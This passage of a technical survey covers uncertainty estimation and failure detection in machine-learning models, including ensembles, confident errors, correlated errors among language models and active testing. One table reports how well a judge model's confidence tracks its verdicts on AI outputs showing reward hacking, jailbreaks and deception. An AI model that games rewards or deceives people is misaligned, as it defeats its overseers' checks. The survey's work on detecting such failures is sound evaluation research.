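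Giving the penalty strength 1 and counting it once for the whole dataset, instead of once per example, fixes this case. The best distribution is then the true Bayesian posterior, which narrows as data accumulate. Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning about epistemic uncertainty has to be Bayesian and needs a prior. The result depends on that prior unless there is a lot of data.

Could a cleverer loss do without the prior? Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, argue that there seems to be no such loss. Imagine a forecaster who believes the second-order distribution $Q$, announces $\hat Q$, and then pays a loss $L(\hat Q, y)$ that depends on the outcome $y$. The forecaster's expected loss is

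$$\mathbb{E}_{p \sim Q}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[L(\hat Q, y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \bar p}\big[L(\hat Q, y)\big],$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of $Q$. The right-hand side doesn't depend on how widely $Q$ spreads around that average.

Suppose Anna knows that her coin is fair, while Ben knows that his has either two heads or two tails, but not which. Both give heads a probability of one half, so any given report about the coin has the same expected loss for both when it is scored against a single flip. A loss that rewards Anna for reporting that her coin is certainly fair therefore rewards Ben equally for reporting the same about his, even though that is false.

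This result applies to methods that learn a second-order distribution by minimising a loss on single outcomes. It doesn't rule out ensembles or the Laplace approximation, which obtain their second-order distributions in other ways. They are open to a different objection, about how epistemic uncertainty is defined.

### Is epistemic uncertainty the reducible kind?

Epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as the uncertainty that more training data can reduce. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that this definition can contradict the mutual information formula.

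His proof uses a construction that works like a machine with a hidden switch, which is on or off with equal probability. In mode 0, the machine prints random bits regardless of the switch. In mode 1, it prints 1 if the switch is on and 0 if it is off. The training data all come from mode 0, and the task is to predict what the machine will print in mode 1. Mutual information counts the full 1 bit of uncertainty as epistemic, because knowing the switch's position would remove it. But a million more examples from mode 0 would reveal nothing about the switch, while a single example from mode 1 would reveal its position.

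Young therefore divides uncertainty into three parts. One is aleatoric, one shrinks with more data of the same kind, and one shrinks only with data from somewhere else.

One could reply that "reducible" always meant reducible by some data, not necessarily by more of the same. Young accepts that few researchers would defend the literal definition, but he argues that they assume it in practice. Some active learning systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more examples from the usual source. Researchers also validate their estimates by showing that the estimates fall as the dataset grows, as Kendall and Gal did. The distinction matters to developers deciding whether to buy more of the same data or different data.

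The contradiction is exact only when the training data contain no examples from mode 1, but Young shows that such examples hardly help if they are rare. Suppose the machine prints the wrong bit 10 percent of the time in mode 1. With no examples from mode 1, the epistemic uncertainty is 0.368 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). Ten examples from mode 1 reduce it to at most about 0.006 nats, but if only one training example in 10,000 comes from mode 1, at least a quarter of the original uncertainty remains after 7,800 training examples.

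New data can even increase epistemic uncertainty. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, and the unknown result of the first stands in for a network's weights. Knowing the first result would not help predict the second, so the uncertainty about the second coin is entirely aleatoric. If the person then reveals only whether the coins match, knowing the first result would determine the second. The total uncertainty about the second coin is still 1 bit, but all of it is now epistemic.

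### What ensembles measure instead

Young also tested whether ensembles detect this kind of ignorance. He trained groups of eight small networks on the noisy version of the problem, where the correct mutual information is 0.368 nats. The measured value was 0.231 early in training but had fallen to 0.00035 by the end. Every member had learned to predict 50/50, which is the best prediction under the logarithmic loss because the switch is equally likely to be on or off. In an ensemble that represented the ignorance correctly, half the members would have given a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1.

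Recalibration can't fix this, because the 50/50 predictions are already perfectly calibrated. Across many such machines, half print 1. The members agree with each other, so their lack of knowledge looks like pure chance.

This experiment applies most directly to networks that learn from many related problems, where training leads every ensemble member to the same best prediction. An ordinary deep ensemble learns from one fixed dataset, and many functions may fit that dataset perfectly. For linear models in this situation, Young proves that the disagreement between members comes entirely from their starting weights.

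A model with two weights shows why an ensemble's variance can change when the lack of knowledge does not. Suppose the model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and $x_2 = 0$ in every training example. Training never changes $w_2$, so each member of the ensemble keeps its starting value. If the developer draws the starting weights with a standard deviation of 1, the ensemble's variance for an input with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$ is 1. With a standard deviation of 2, it is 4. The training data are the same in both cases, and so is the lack of knowledge about $w_2$. Young confirmed the general formula on ensembles of 256 linear models, with a median error of 1.9 percent.

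This second result matters less if a tester only needs to rank inputs. As long as the prior treats all the weights alike, the ensemble variance is wrong by the same factor for every input, so it gives the same ranking as the correct Bayesian variance. In the model with two weights, an input with a large $x_2$ correctly gets a high score with any choice of starting weights. The proof covers only linear models, but it gives some support to the view that an ensemble can rank inputs well even when its values are meaningless. The experiment with the switch doesn't support this view, because the disagreement disappeared.

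### Two answers to the same question

Anna's and Ben's situations look alike because each of them sees only one toss. A second toss of the same coin would distinguish them, because Anna's two tosses would match half the time and Ben's would always match.

The same idea works for a classifier. Suppose it gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 for a large group of blurry photographs. Perhaps each photograph is ambiguous, and annotators choose at random. Or perhaps half of them clearly show cats and half clearly show dogs, and the classifier can't tell which is which. With one label per photograph, the labels are half "cat" and half "dog" in both cases. With labels from two independent annotators, the two labels agree for about half the photographs in the first case and for all of them in the second.

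If $p$ is the true probability of "cat" for a photograph and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two independent labels, with 1 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", then across the group

$$P(y_1 = 1,\, y_2 = 1) - P(y_1 = 1)^2 = \mathbb{E}[p^2] - \mathbb{E}[p]^2 = \mathrm{Var}(p) .$$

The left-hand side contains only frequencies that a developer can count. The right-hand side measures how much the true probabilities differ among photographs that the classifier treats alike, and these differences are what the classifier doesn't know. In the ambiguous case, the result is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. In the other case, both labels are "cat" for half of the photographs, so the result is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25.

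Johnson and colleagues (2024) use pairs of answers to train networks in this way and prove guarantees for the resulting uncertainty. In *Provable uncertainty decomposition via higher-order calibration*, Ahdritz and colleagues (2025) do the same for a property they call higher-order calibration. Their work avoids the impossibility argument because the loss no longer depends on a single outcome.

The calculation needs at least two answers for the same input, which developers rarely have. Most datasets have only one label per photograph, though CIFAR-10H is an exception. The answers also have to be independent. If the second annotator copies the first, the pairs always agree, and ambiguous photographs look like gaps in the classifier's knowledge. If all the annotators independently mistake wolves for huskies, the calculation won't reveal the error.

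The equation also describes groups of inputs rather than single inputs, and it holds only for groups from which the developer has collected pairs. In Young's example, those pairs would have to come from mode 1. For a text-to-image model, the developer would need several independently made pictures for each caption, including captions about the unusual subjects that a tester worries about.

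## Which failures come with high uncertainty, and which do not?

An uncertainty score can help a tester even if it measures lack of knowledge badly, as long as failures tend to get high scores. This is true of some kinds of failure but rarely of others. Once a tester sets a threshold for "high", each output is either a failure or a success and has either high or low uncertainty. Researchers have documented examples of all four combinations.

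| | The output is a failure | The output is correct |
|---|---|---|
| **High uncertainty** | A robot trained to pick up a green cup fails to pick up a black one | A language model answers a trivia question correctly but gives the answer a low probability |
| **Low uncertainty** | An image classifier labels an American Eskimo dog a Siberian husky | An image classifier recognises a car |

The robot example comes from Lee and Har's experiments, in which failed attempts usually showed more disagreement than successful ones. Lafon and colleagues give the dog as an example of a confident mistake. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues found many correct answers with low certainty. The classifier in *ShiftGuard* (2026), which sorts photographs into ten classes, recognised 97.1 percent of the cars.

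The threshold matters because a model can be confident in almost all its answers. On a sample of 1,000 images, the *ShiftGuard* classifier gave its answers an average probability of 0.981, but only 92.4 percent of them were right. Even if all 924 correct answers had a probability of exactly 1, the 76 wrong ones would have to average 0.75 to give that overall average. A tester who checked only answers below 0.5 would therefore miss many of the errors, although the errors may still have lower probabilities than most of the correct answers.

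Even with a useful uncertainty ranking, a tester can miss failures. Suppose a tester has 10,000 prompts for an image generator, 500 of which lead to failures, and checks the images for the 1,000 most uncertain prompts.

| Prompts (invented numbers) | Failures | Correct | Share that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 most uncertain | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Other 9,000 | 200 | 8,800 | 2.2% |

A random thousand would contain about 50 failures, so the score raises the hit rate from 5 to 30 percent. If the order within each row is random, the AUROC is about 0.76, which is respectable for a real detector.

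But the remaining 200 failures may all belong to one region that the tester has never seen. Suppose 250 of the prompts ask for a clock showing a particular time, and the generator confidently draws ten past ten for 200 of them, as in watch advertisements. The 1,000 most uncertain prompts include none of these clock failures, even though they include six times as many failures overall as a random 1,000 would. The random 1,000 would include about 20 of the clock failures, enough for the tester to notice the pattern.

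### Failures that tend to show

The best evidence that some failures come with high uncertainty is from tests on shifted inputs. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) tested each ImageNet classifier on 77 shifted test sets. These contained photographs with added noise, blur and other corruptions, drawings and other renditions of the usual objects, and natural photographs that are unusually hard to classify. The simplest uncertainty score is softmax confidence, the highest probability that the classifier gives to any class. For ViT-B/16, a common image classifier, this score detected errors with an average AUROC of 0.854 on the shifted images, only slightly below the 0.878 on ordinary test photographs.

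Distribution shift makes a classifier less accurate, but the resulting errors still tend to have lower confidence than the correct answers. A plausible reason is that blur or noise weakens the evidence for every class, which brings the scores of the leading classes closer together.

Unfamiliar languages and rare classes can also raise uncertainty. Finnish prompts had higher EMoE scores on average than English ones, and DECU's ensemble members disagreed more about classes with few training images, although the scores overlapped a lot in both cases.

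Rarity can also have the opposite effect, because a classifier learns how common each class is. Suppose 90 percent of the eye scans in a training set are healthy and 10 percent are diseased, and a new scan has features that are twice as common in diseased eyes. By Bayes' rule, the odds are

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{1}{2} = 4.5$$

to 1 in favour of "healthy", a probability of 0.82. In a clinic where half the patients are diseased, the correct odds are 2 to 1 in favour of "diseased". The classifier is then confident in the less likely answer precisely because the disease was rare in its training data.

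### Errors learned from the training data

Something like this seems to happen with real retinal scans. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, made six mild changes to each image, such as a small rotation or a little noise, and recorded how often the classifier's label stayed the same. On the OCTMNIST retinal scans, many wrong labels stayed the same despite these changes. Training the whole network on retinal scans, even from scratch, didn't remove the problem.

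The official training and test sets contain the diagnoses in different proportions. Correcting for this closed about 40 percent of the gap between the classifiers' stability and their accuracy. Kalita and Singh also reproduced the pattern by changing the class proportions in a set of ordinary photographs. The difference in proportions therefore explains part of the confident error, but more than half of the gap has some other cause.

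A classifier can also learn a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what people mean by the label. If nearly every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, each member of an ensemble can learn to rely on the grass. The members may then all label a goat in a meadow as a cow. An ensemble can also agree on an error that comes from a shared bias in training, as the ten networks did when they missed the oscillating curve in the experiment by Jiménez and colleagues.

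More data of the same kind would only reinforce the error, as it would for wolves that annotators label as huskies. Photographs of goats in meadows and cows on beaches would correct it, but a tester would have to suspect the failure already to know to collect them.

### Confident errors far from the data, and close to it

A classifier can become more confident as an input moves away from everything it was trained on. Its last layer computes the score of each class as a weighted sum of features. Leaving aside constant offsets, an unusual input that triples every feature also triples every score. If two classes have scores of 2 and 0, the first has a probability of

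$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^0} \approx 0.88 .$$

When the input is three times as far from the origin of the feature space, the scores are 6 and 0, and the classifier gives the higher-scoring class a probability of 0.998.

An input's distance from the training data can be worse than chance at detecting errors. Shin and Kim tested the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from the class centres and adjusts for how much each feature normally varies. On the shifted images, its AUROC for detecting errors was 0.807 for the classifier ConvNeXt-B and 0.423 for ViT-B/16. Chance is 0.5, so the images ViT-B/16 classified correctly were, more often than not, farther from the class centres than the ones it got wrong.

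Shin and Kim nevertheless argue that the features contain information that softmax confidence misses. ViT-B/16 describes each image with 768 features, but its confidence is a single number. Small changes to the features affect confidence along only one direction in this 768-dimensional space, so the features can move in the other 767 directions without changing it. Some of these movements could indicate that the input is unusual.

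Their detector, CANARY, discards the 512 directions in which the features vary most, because these mainly distinguish the classes. In the remaining 256 directions, it measures how far the input is from correctly classified training images of the predicted class, then combines this distance with softmax confidence. Like other distance-based methods, CANARY cannot detect an input whose features look typical of the wrong class.

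Deliberate attacks can produce confident errors very close to the data. Kalita and Singh used a standard attack that changes each pixel by at most 2 of 255 brightness levels to push the image towards a wrong label. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of only 0.37 for telling attacked images from clean ones, so the attacked images usually had the higher confidence. Checking whether the label stayed the same after mild changes to the image raised the AUROC to 0.83. An attacker who knows about this check can design images that pass it, but far fewer of those attacks succeed.

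### Confident falsehoods

Language models can also give wrong answers with high certainty to questions they can answer correctly. Simhi and colleagues tested this on models with 7 to 27 billion weights. They selected trivia and search-engine questions that a model had answered correctly in all six attempts, then asked them again after a short introduction, such as one written in the voice of a child who wants help with a school project. The models then answered some of these questions incorrectly.

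They measured certainty in three ways: by the probability of the answer's first token, by how far that probability exceeded the second most likely token's, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that minimised the number of confident wrong answers plus the number of uncertain correct ones. Between 10 and 40 percent of the wrong answers still counted as confident.

Models trained to follow instructions were more confident in their errors. With the child's introduction, about 20 percent of the original Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. For the version trained to follow instructions, about 20 percent had a probability of at least 0.9. The 27-billion-weight Gemma model did no better than the 9-billion-weight one.

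These confident errors recur on the same questions more often than chance would predict. Simhi and colleagues repeated the test with another introduction, about two students preparing for an exam. Of the trivia questions that Mistral got confidently wrong with at least one introduction, it got 28 percent confidently wrong with both. For randomly chosen errors, the overlap was about 5 percent.

An overlap of 28 percent also means that most of these errors depend on the introduction, so a tester could look for them by asking each question in several ways and comparing the answers. Sampling many answers to one version of the question would often miss them, because those answers agree.

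This remedy doesn't work for a falsehood that the model has learned firmly and repeats however the question is worded. Only a comparison with an outside source would expose it. Simhi and colleagues excluded such cases by design, so their figure of 10 to 40 percent doesn't measure how common they are.

### Errors that different models share

Comparing the model under test with other companies' models might avoid this problem, since they were trained separately. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how well this could work. They took models' published answers to multiple-choice questions and looked at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong.

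| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

So on Helm, comparing two models would miss 60 percent of the errors they both make. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. Pairs of more accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for company, design and size. In one extreme case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two.

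The chance figures are accurate only if all wrong options are equally tempting. Test writers often include one option that matches a common mistake, so some of the agreement may come from the questions rather than from similarities in training. Whatever the cause, a tester can't detect a shared error by comparing answers.

Shared errors also distort tests in which one language model judges another. Suppose a judge can answer 80 percent of the questions correctly and the model under test 60 percent, and both are wrong on 15 percent. They are then both right on 55 percent. If the judge counts an answer as correct whenever it matches its own, and their wrong answers match 60 percent of the time, the measured accuracy is

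$$55 + 0.6 \times 15 = 64 \text{ percent},$$

which is too high. If the wrong answers matched only a third of the time, the result would be 60 percent, which happens to be exactly right. Kim and colleagues found the same kind of inflation on real data. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. In the main test by Hayes and colleagues, a language model used as a judge had an AUROC of only 0.532 for telling right answers from wrong ones.

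However, shared errors may help a detector that learns from labelled failures, because one model's mistakes then help predict another's. When Hayes and colleagues trained their detector on answers from four strong models, its average AUROC on eleven new models was 0.649. Adding answers from three weaker models, which supplied more examples of errors, raised it to 0.814.

### Outputs that fit the data but breach a human standard

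A model can also learn its training data perfectly and still fail by the standard people set. Suppose 90 percent of the training pictures captioned "a nurse" show a woman, and the developer wants equal numbers of women and men. Five generators that learn the data perfectly will each draw a woman 90 percent of the time. They agree exactly, so the epistemic uncertainty about the nurse's gender is zero.

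Total uncertainty falls as the gender stereotype gets stronger. The entropy of the nurse's gender is 1 bit for an equal split, 0.47 bits for 90 percent women and 0.08 bits for 99 percent. A tester who ranked professions by this entropy, from highest to lowest, would examine those that meet the standard of an equal split first and the most stereotyped ones last. Sagar and colleagues measured a skew towards men in Stable Diffusion by counting the people in the pictures.

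The problem also affects the uncertainty of models that judge a generator's output. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested Jev, a model that judges whether an AI system's output shows a failure and reports its confidence in each verdict. The AUROC below measures how well this confidence separates Jev's correct verdicts from its wrong ones.

| Kind of failure | AUROC of Jev's confidence |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | 0.878 |
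| Jailbreaks (getting around a model's safety rules) | 0.846 |
| Deception | 0.807 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 0.575 |
| Social bias | 0.355 |

For social bias, Jev's wrong verdicts usually had higher confidence than its correct ones, and the most confident tenth of its verdicts were all wrong. In these tests, Jev answered one generic question about every kind of failure, and that question didn't describe what the annotators had labelled as social bias. Jev could therefore have high confidence in its answer to that question even when its verdict was wrong by the annotators' standard. Jev's confidence is not the uncertainty of the model under test, but any model's confidence score is informative only about the standard that the model was trained or asked to apply.

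### High uncertainty without failure

In the invented example, 700 of the 1,000 pictures the tester checks are fine. Open-ended prompts are one reason to expect so many false alarms. A request to name a cat has many good answers, so it can produce high entropy. Measuring disagreement among ensemble members doesn't reliably avoid the problem, because each member may give the highest probability to a different name.

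A model can be needlessly uncertain even when a question has one right answer. Simhi and colleagues found uncertain correct answers to questions that the same model had answered correctly six times out of six. The introduction alone was enough to lower its certainty. Uncertain correct answers and confident wrong ones also overlap in certainty, which limits how well a tester can separate them by moving the threshold. A stricter threshold flags more of the confident errors but also more correct answers.

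A tester can reduce these false alarms by ranking each prompt only against similar ones. For example, the tester can compare prompts for a clock at a given time with each other rather than with "a dream", which has many correct pictures. This does not help find a region where the generator is confidently wrong throughout.

### Which scores detect failures best?

Separate groups of researchers long studied how to detect wrong answers, detect unfamiliar inputs and calibrate confidence, and each tested its methods in its own way. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared methods from all three fields on the same image classifiers. It scored each method by the error rate among the remaining answers, averaged as more of the least confident ones were discarded. No method consistently beat softmax confidence. Some did better on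 images from classes the classifier had never learned, but not on more realistic kinds of shift.

On photographs of animals from automatic cameras, Jaeger and colleagues found that mutual information from Monte Carlo dropout had no special advantage in recognising new classes, although in theory this measure of epistemic uncertainty should be especially good at it. They left some classes out of training and included them in the test. For one type of network, mutual information gave an average error rate of 0.218, about the same as softmax confidence at 0.217. The aleatoric part of the dropout uncertainty did better, at 0.175. For a second type of network, both parts gave 0.161. The main comparison didn't include deep ensembles, so it doesn't show how well they do.

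Jaeger and colleagues also found that ordinary rounding can make softmax confidence look worse than it is. Computers often store probabilities in a 32-bit format, which rounds values extremely close to 1 to exactly 1. This happened to about 82 percent of one very accurate classifier's answers on CIFAR-10, so those answers could no longer be ranked. Using 64 bits raised the AUROC from 0.859 to 0.949, a larger improvement than most new methods offer.

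Newer work on image classifiers has mostly confirmed that softmax confidence is hard to beat with information from the same trained network. In *ShiftGuard*, the entropy of the probabilities ranked the images almost exactly as softmax confidence did, and adding a distance between features made error detection worse. Shin and Kim compared 19 existing scores, including softmax confidence, with a new one, CANARY. Each of the other 18 existing scores did worse than softmax confidence on some test sets. CANARY matched or beat softmax confidence on 382 of the 385 combinations of classifier and test set, but the gains were very small.

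| Classifier and images | AUROC of the usual confidence score | Alternative | AUROC of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, shifted ImageNet | 0.8537 | CANARY | 0.8545 |
| EfficientNet-B4, shifted ImageNet | 0.8318 | CANARY | 0.8406 |
| ViT-B/16, shifted ImageNet | 0.8537 | Distance to the nearest training images | 0.4939 |
| CLIP, ordinary ImageNet | 0.808 | Laplace approximation (BayesVLM) | 0.815 |
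| CLIP, ordinary ImageNet | 0.808 | ViLU, trained on labelled errors | 0.895 |

CANARY helped most where softmax confidence was weakest. It adds only about 50 microseconds per image, so even a small gain may be worth having. The Laplace approximation, the only method in the table that estimates uncertainty about the weights, improved the AUROC by 0.007.

Checking whether a label survives small changes to the image is slower and usually less accurate. For one group of networks, Kalita and Singh found that the AUROC was 0.057 lower than for softmax confidence, with 8 to 15 times as much computation. They also explain why the check adds so little. Let $\gamma$ be the lead of the winning class's score over the runner-up, and let $\Delta$ be the change in all the scores when the image changes. The label can flip only if

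$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert .$$

If the leading scores are 5 and 2, for instance, a rotation that lowers the first by 1 and raises the second by 1 leaves them at 4 and 3, and the label stays the same. Flips therefore occur mostly in images with a small lead, most of which already have low softmax confidence. The check could still help if wrong answers had larger score changes than correct answers with the same lead, but among clean images with similar leads, the size of the change predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.515, where 0.5 is chance. The check did add information on noisy images, though the improvement didn't carry over to other kinds of shift.

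Training on labelled errors makes a bigger difference. Lafon and colleagues trained a detector, ViLU, to predict CLIP's mistakes, and it reached an AUROC of 0.895 on ImageNet. It needed only about 2.5 percent of the training data to beat the usual confidence score. It can also learn to detect confusions that the confidence score misses, such as when CLIP labels a container ship an ocean liner.

This advantage shrinks when the detector moves to new data. Lafon and colleagues trained ViLU on captioned images from the web and then applied it to 12 classification datasets without further training. At a threshold with a true positive rate of 95 percent, the average false positive rate fell only from 70.5 percent with the usual confidence score to 68.6 percent with ViLU. Lafon and colleagues write that ViLU did better on all 12 datasets, but their results show that it did worse on four. On photographs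 of car models, the false positive rate rose from 73.4 to 84.1 percent.

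## Can uncertainty guide the search for failure regions?

Softmax confidence, ViLU and similar scores rank inputs that someone has already collected. To find a failure region, a tester also has to think of inputs in that region and then notice what the failures have in common.

People often design the inputs by hand. For *FineGRAIN* (2025), a benchmark for text-to-image models, researchers sorted user complaints into 27 kinds of failure, wrote 25 to 30 prompts for each and had people label the resulting images. Every failure comes with a description, but the benchmark covers only weaknesses that some user has already complained about.

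Software can help with the grouping. *Failure Atlas* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2025) reports that early methods clustered failed images by features from a model such as CLIP, then looked for a phrase to describe each cluster. The clusters were often hard to interpret. Newer methods tag every image, for instance with "night" or "rain", and then group them by tag. If the tested model fails on 5 percent of all images but on 40 percent of those with both tags, the tags describe a failure region. Neither approach can find a region that the test set leaves out.

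An uncertainty score might help a tester choose new inputs. The tester could compute it for thousands of candidates, then run the model and pay for human judgements only on those with high scores. But the score could measure either the uncertainty of the model under test or the tester's uncertainty about that model, and the two lead to different searches.

### The model's uncertainty and the tester's

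Suppose a tester generates 100 pictures of clocks, 50 of which are wrong, and two pictures of violins, one of which is wrong. The observed failure rate is 50 percent in both cases. If the tester initially considered every failure rate equally plausible, the estimate now has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points for clocks and 22 for violins. If the tester generated 98 more pictures of violins and half of them were wrong, the standard deviation for violins would fall to about 5 points.

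This is the tester's epistemic uncertainty about where the generator fails. Requesting more pictures does not change the generator's own epistemic uncertainty, which is about what a clock or a violin should look like.

| | Uncertainty of the model under test | Uncertainty of the tester's surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| What it is about | the right output for an input | whether the model fails on an input |
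| What reduces it | training the model on more relevant data | testing more inputs |
| What it requires | several plausible versions of the model, or a substitute for them | a record of inputs and verdicts |
| Works for closed models | rarely | yes |

The surrogate can be a small model, so estimating its uncertainty takes little computation. High uncertainty is only a reason to try an input, and the surrogate's estimated failure rate is the prediction of failure.

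### Ranking a test set by the model's uncertainty

Software engineers use the model's own uncertainty for test prioritisation, which means deciding which inputs in a large unlabelled test set people should label first, so that failures turn up early. *DeepGini* (2019) does this for classifiers with the score

$$1 - \sum_k p_k^2 ,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class $k$. The score is 0.5 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and about 0.02 for 0.99 and 0.01.

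The usual measure of success is the average percentage of faults detected (APFD). If $k$ of $n$ inputs are failures and the $i$-th failure appears at position $o_i$ in the ranking, then

$$\text{APFD} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i o_i}{kn} + \frac{1}{2n} .$$

In the five-input example that introduced AUROC, the two failures ranked first and third, so the APFD is $1 - 4/10 + 1/10 = 0.7$. The best possible ranking of those inputs would score 0.8 and the worst 0.2. If we rescale this range to run from 0 to 1, 0.7 becomes 5/6, the same as the AUROC. The two measures always agree after this rescaling, so test prioritisation is the same task as failure detection.

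On the MNIST handwritten digits, *DeepGini* reports an APFD of 0.984. Four other methods, which look for inputs that activate the network's units in new ways, scored between 0.023 and 0.658. The lowest-scoring method ordered the inputs so much worse than random that reversing its order would have given 0.977. A replication, *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (2022), confirmed that DeepGini is fast and effective, but found no significant difference between it and other scores computed from softmax probabilities, such as entropy.

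Even a good ranking of digit images by uncertainty leaves most of the search for failure regions undone. The hundred most uncertain images may all be badly written sevens, which reveal only one region. A region where the model is confidently wrong stays near the bottom of the list. The method also needs class probabilities, which text-to-image models don't produce.

### Estimating the error rate from disagreement

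Disagreement between networks can also be used to estimate how often a model fails overall, without labels. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained the same network twice on the same data, with different starting weights or a different order of examples. The share of new images on which the two copies gave different answers was approximately equal to the error rate.

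The match between disagreement and error rates is surprising because two copies that are each wrong on 10 percent of the images could disagree on anywhere from none of them, if they make identical mistakes, to 20 percent, if they never err on the same image. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues on small photographs and house numbers, the error rate was typically 1 to 1.3 times the disagreement rate. A similar relationship held even when networks got more than half of the images wrong.

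Calibration explains why. Suppose that for a group of photographs, 80 percent of the networks that this training procedure could produce answer "cat" and 20 percent answer "dog". Two randomly chosen networks disagree with probability

$$1 - (0.8^2 + 0.2^2) = 0.32 .$$

If the ensemble is calibrated, 80 percent of the photographs show cats. A randomly chosen network is then right with probability $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$, so its error rate is also 0.32. If only 60 percent of the photographs show cats, the error rate rises to 0.44, but the disagreement stays at 0.32.

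Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular, because checking whether the ensemble is calibrated on new data requires labels, and with those labels one could measure the error rate directly. They also found that calibration gets worse as the members disagree more, which is where a tester would most like to rely on it. Jiang and colleagues had already seen exceptions when they moved pretrained networks between photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The equality roughly held for most combinations, but not for networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

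Disagreement has the same formula as *DeepGini*'s score, except that it uses vote shares instead of one network's probabilities. As Kirsch and Gal point out, it therefore measures total uncertainty, not just the epistemic part.

The equality can also hold for a whole test set but fail in every region of it. For example, an ensemble might classify two groups of 100 photographs, with 80% of its networks labelling each photograph "cat" and 20% labelling it "not cat". If all the photographs in the first group show cats and only 60 in the second do, 160 of the 200 photographs show cats, so the ensemble is perfectly calibrated overall. The networks' average error rate is 0.32, as predicted, but it is 0.20 in the first group and 0.44 in the second. Disagreement is the same in both groups, so a tester can't use it to tell which is worse.

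### Active testing

If labels are available but expensive, the tester can choose which inputs to label. In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) developed a way to estimate a model's average loss from a few labels.

1. Train a surrogate that predicts the correct label of each input.
2. For each unlabelled input, compute the loss that the model under test would have if the surrogate's prediction were right.
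3. Pick an input at random, with a probability proportional to that expected loss.
4. Have someone label it, record the actual loss and, if there is enough computing time, retrain the surrogate with the new label.

The surrogate here predicts labels, and the expected loss turns these predictions into an estimate of where the model fails. If the surrogate gives class $y$ a probability $\pi_y$ and the model under test gives it $f_y$, the expected logarithmic loss is

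$$-\sum_y \pi_y \log_2 f_y .$$

Suppose the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 and the surrogate gives it 0.5. The expected loss is 3.33 bits. The entropy of the model's prediction is only 0.08 bits, so a tester who relied on entropy would be about 41 times less likely to pick this photograph. An independent surrogate can therefore direct the search towards confident errors that are not visible in the model's own uncertainty.

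Inputs with a high expected loss are overrepresented in the resulting sample, so a plain average of their losses would make the model look worse than it is. Kossen and colleagues correct this by multiplying the $m$-th recorded loss by

$$v_m = 1 - \frac{N-M}{N-m}\cdot\frac{r_m - 1}{r_m},$$

where $N$ is the number of inputs and $M$ the number of labels the tester can afford. The ratio $r_m$ is the probability with which the method picked that input, divided by its probability under a random choice among the inputs still unlabelled. With 100 inputs and 10 labels, a first pick with three times the random rate ($r_1 = 3$) gets a weight of 0.39. A first pick with half the random rate gets 1.91.

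Kossen and colleagues compared this method with random sampling for the same number of labels. They trained each model on only 250 images and first used it as its own surrogate, which amounts to sampling by its entropy. The resulting estimates were more precise than with random sampling for a Bayesian network on handwritten digits, but less precise for ResNet-18, an ordinary network, on pictures of clothing. Using a random forest, a much simpler kind of model, as the surrogate gave the best results for ResNet-18 because the forest made different mistakes from the network.

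In another test, on the Bayesian network, sampling by mutual information did worse than sampling by entropy. Kossen and colleagues explain that noisy inputs also add to the average loss, so mutual information, which ignores aleatoric uncertainty, misses part of that loss. This is direct evidence against using epistemic uncertainty alone, at least when the aim is to measure the loss.

On full-sized training sets, the surrogate was a deep ensemble. Sampling guided by it needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling to reach the same precision on the easier image sets, and about half as many on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The ensemble's members were the same kind of network as the model under test, yet they identified most of the model's highest-loss confident mistakes, so not every network of that kind makes those mistakes.

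### Active testing of language models

Retraining a surrogate after every label would take too much computation for large language models. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, instead put a few labelled examples into the prompt of an existing language model and use its predictions throughout, without training it. On four text classification tasks, with budgets of up to 400 labels, this reduced the error of the estimated loss by a median of 32 percent compared with random sampling.

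The surrogate could be much smaller than the model under test. The 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 worked well for evaluating the 70-billion-weight version. Berrada and colleagues could even choose the inputs by the small model's entropy alone, without first running the large model on them. This is enough to estimate an average, but because the choice depends only on the small model's uncertainty, it would not direct testing toward a weakness that only the large model has.

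Active testing did worse than random sampling in one case, when Berrada and colleagues used the larger surrogate to evaluate the 70-billion-weight model on film reviews. Of the 45 inputs with the highest losses, 75 percent were mislabelled. When they removed the 136 inputs with the highest losses, the problem disappeared. A tester who uses a good surrogate to look for failures is likely to find annotators' mistakes among the first results.

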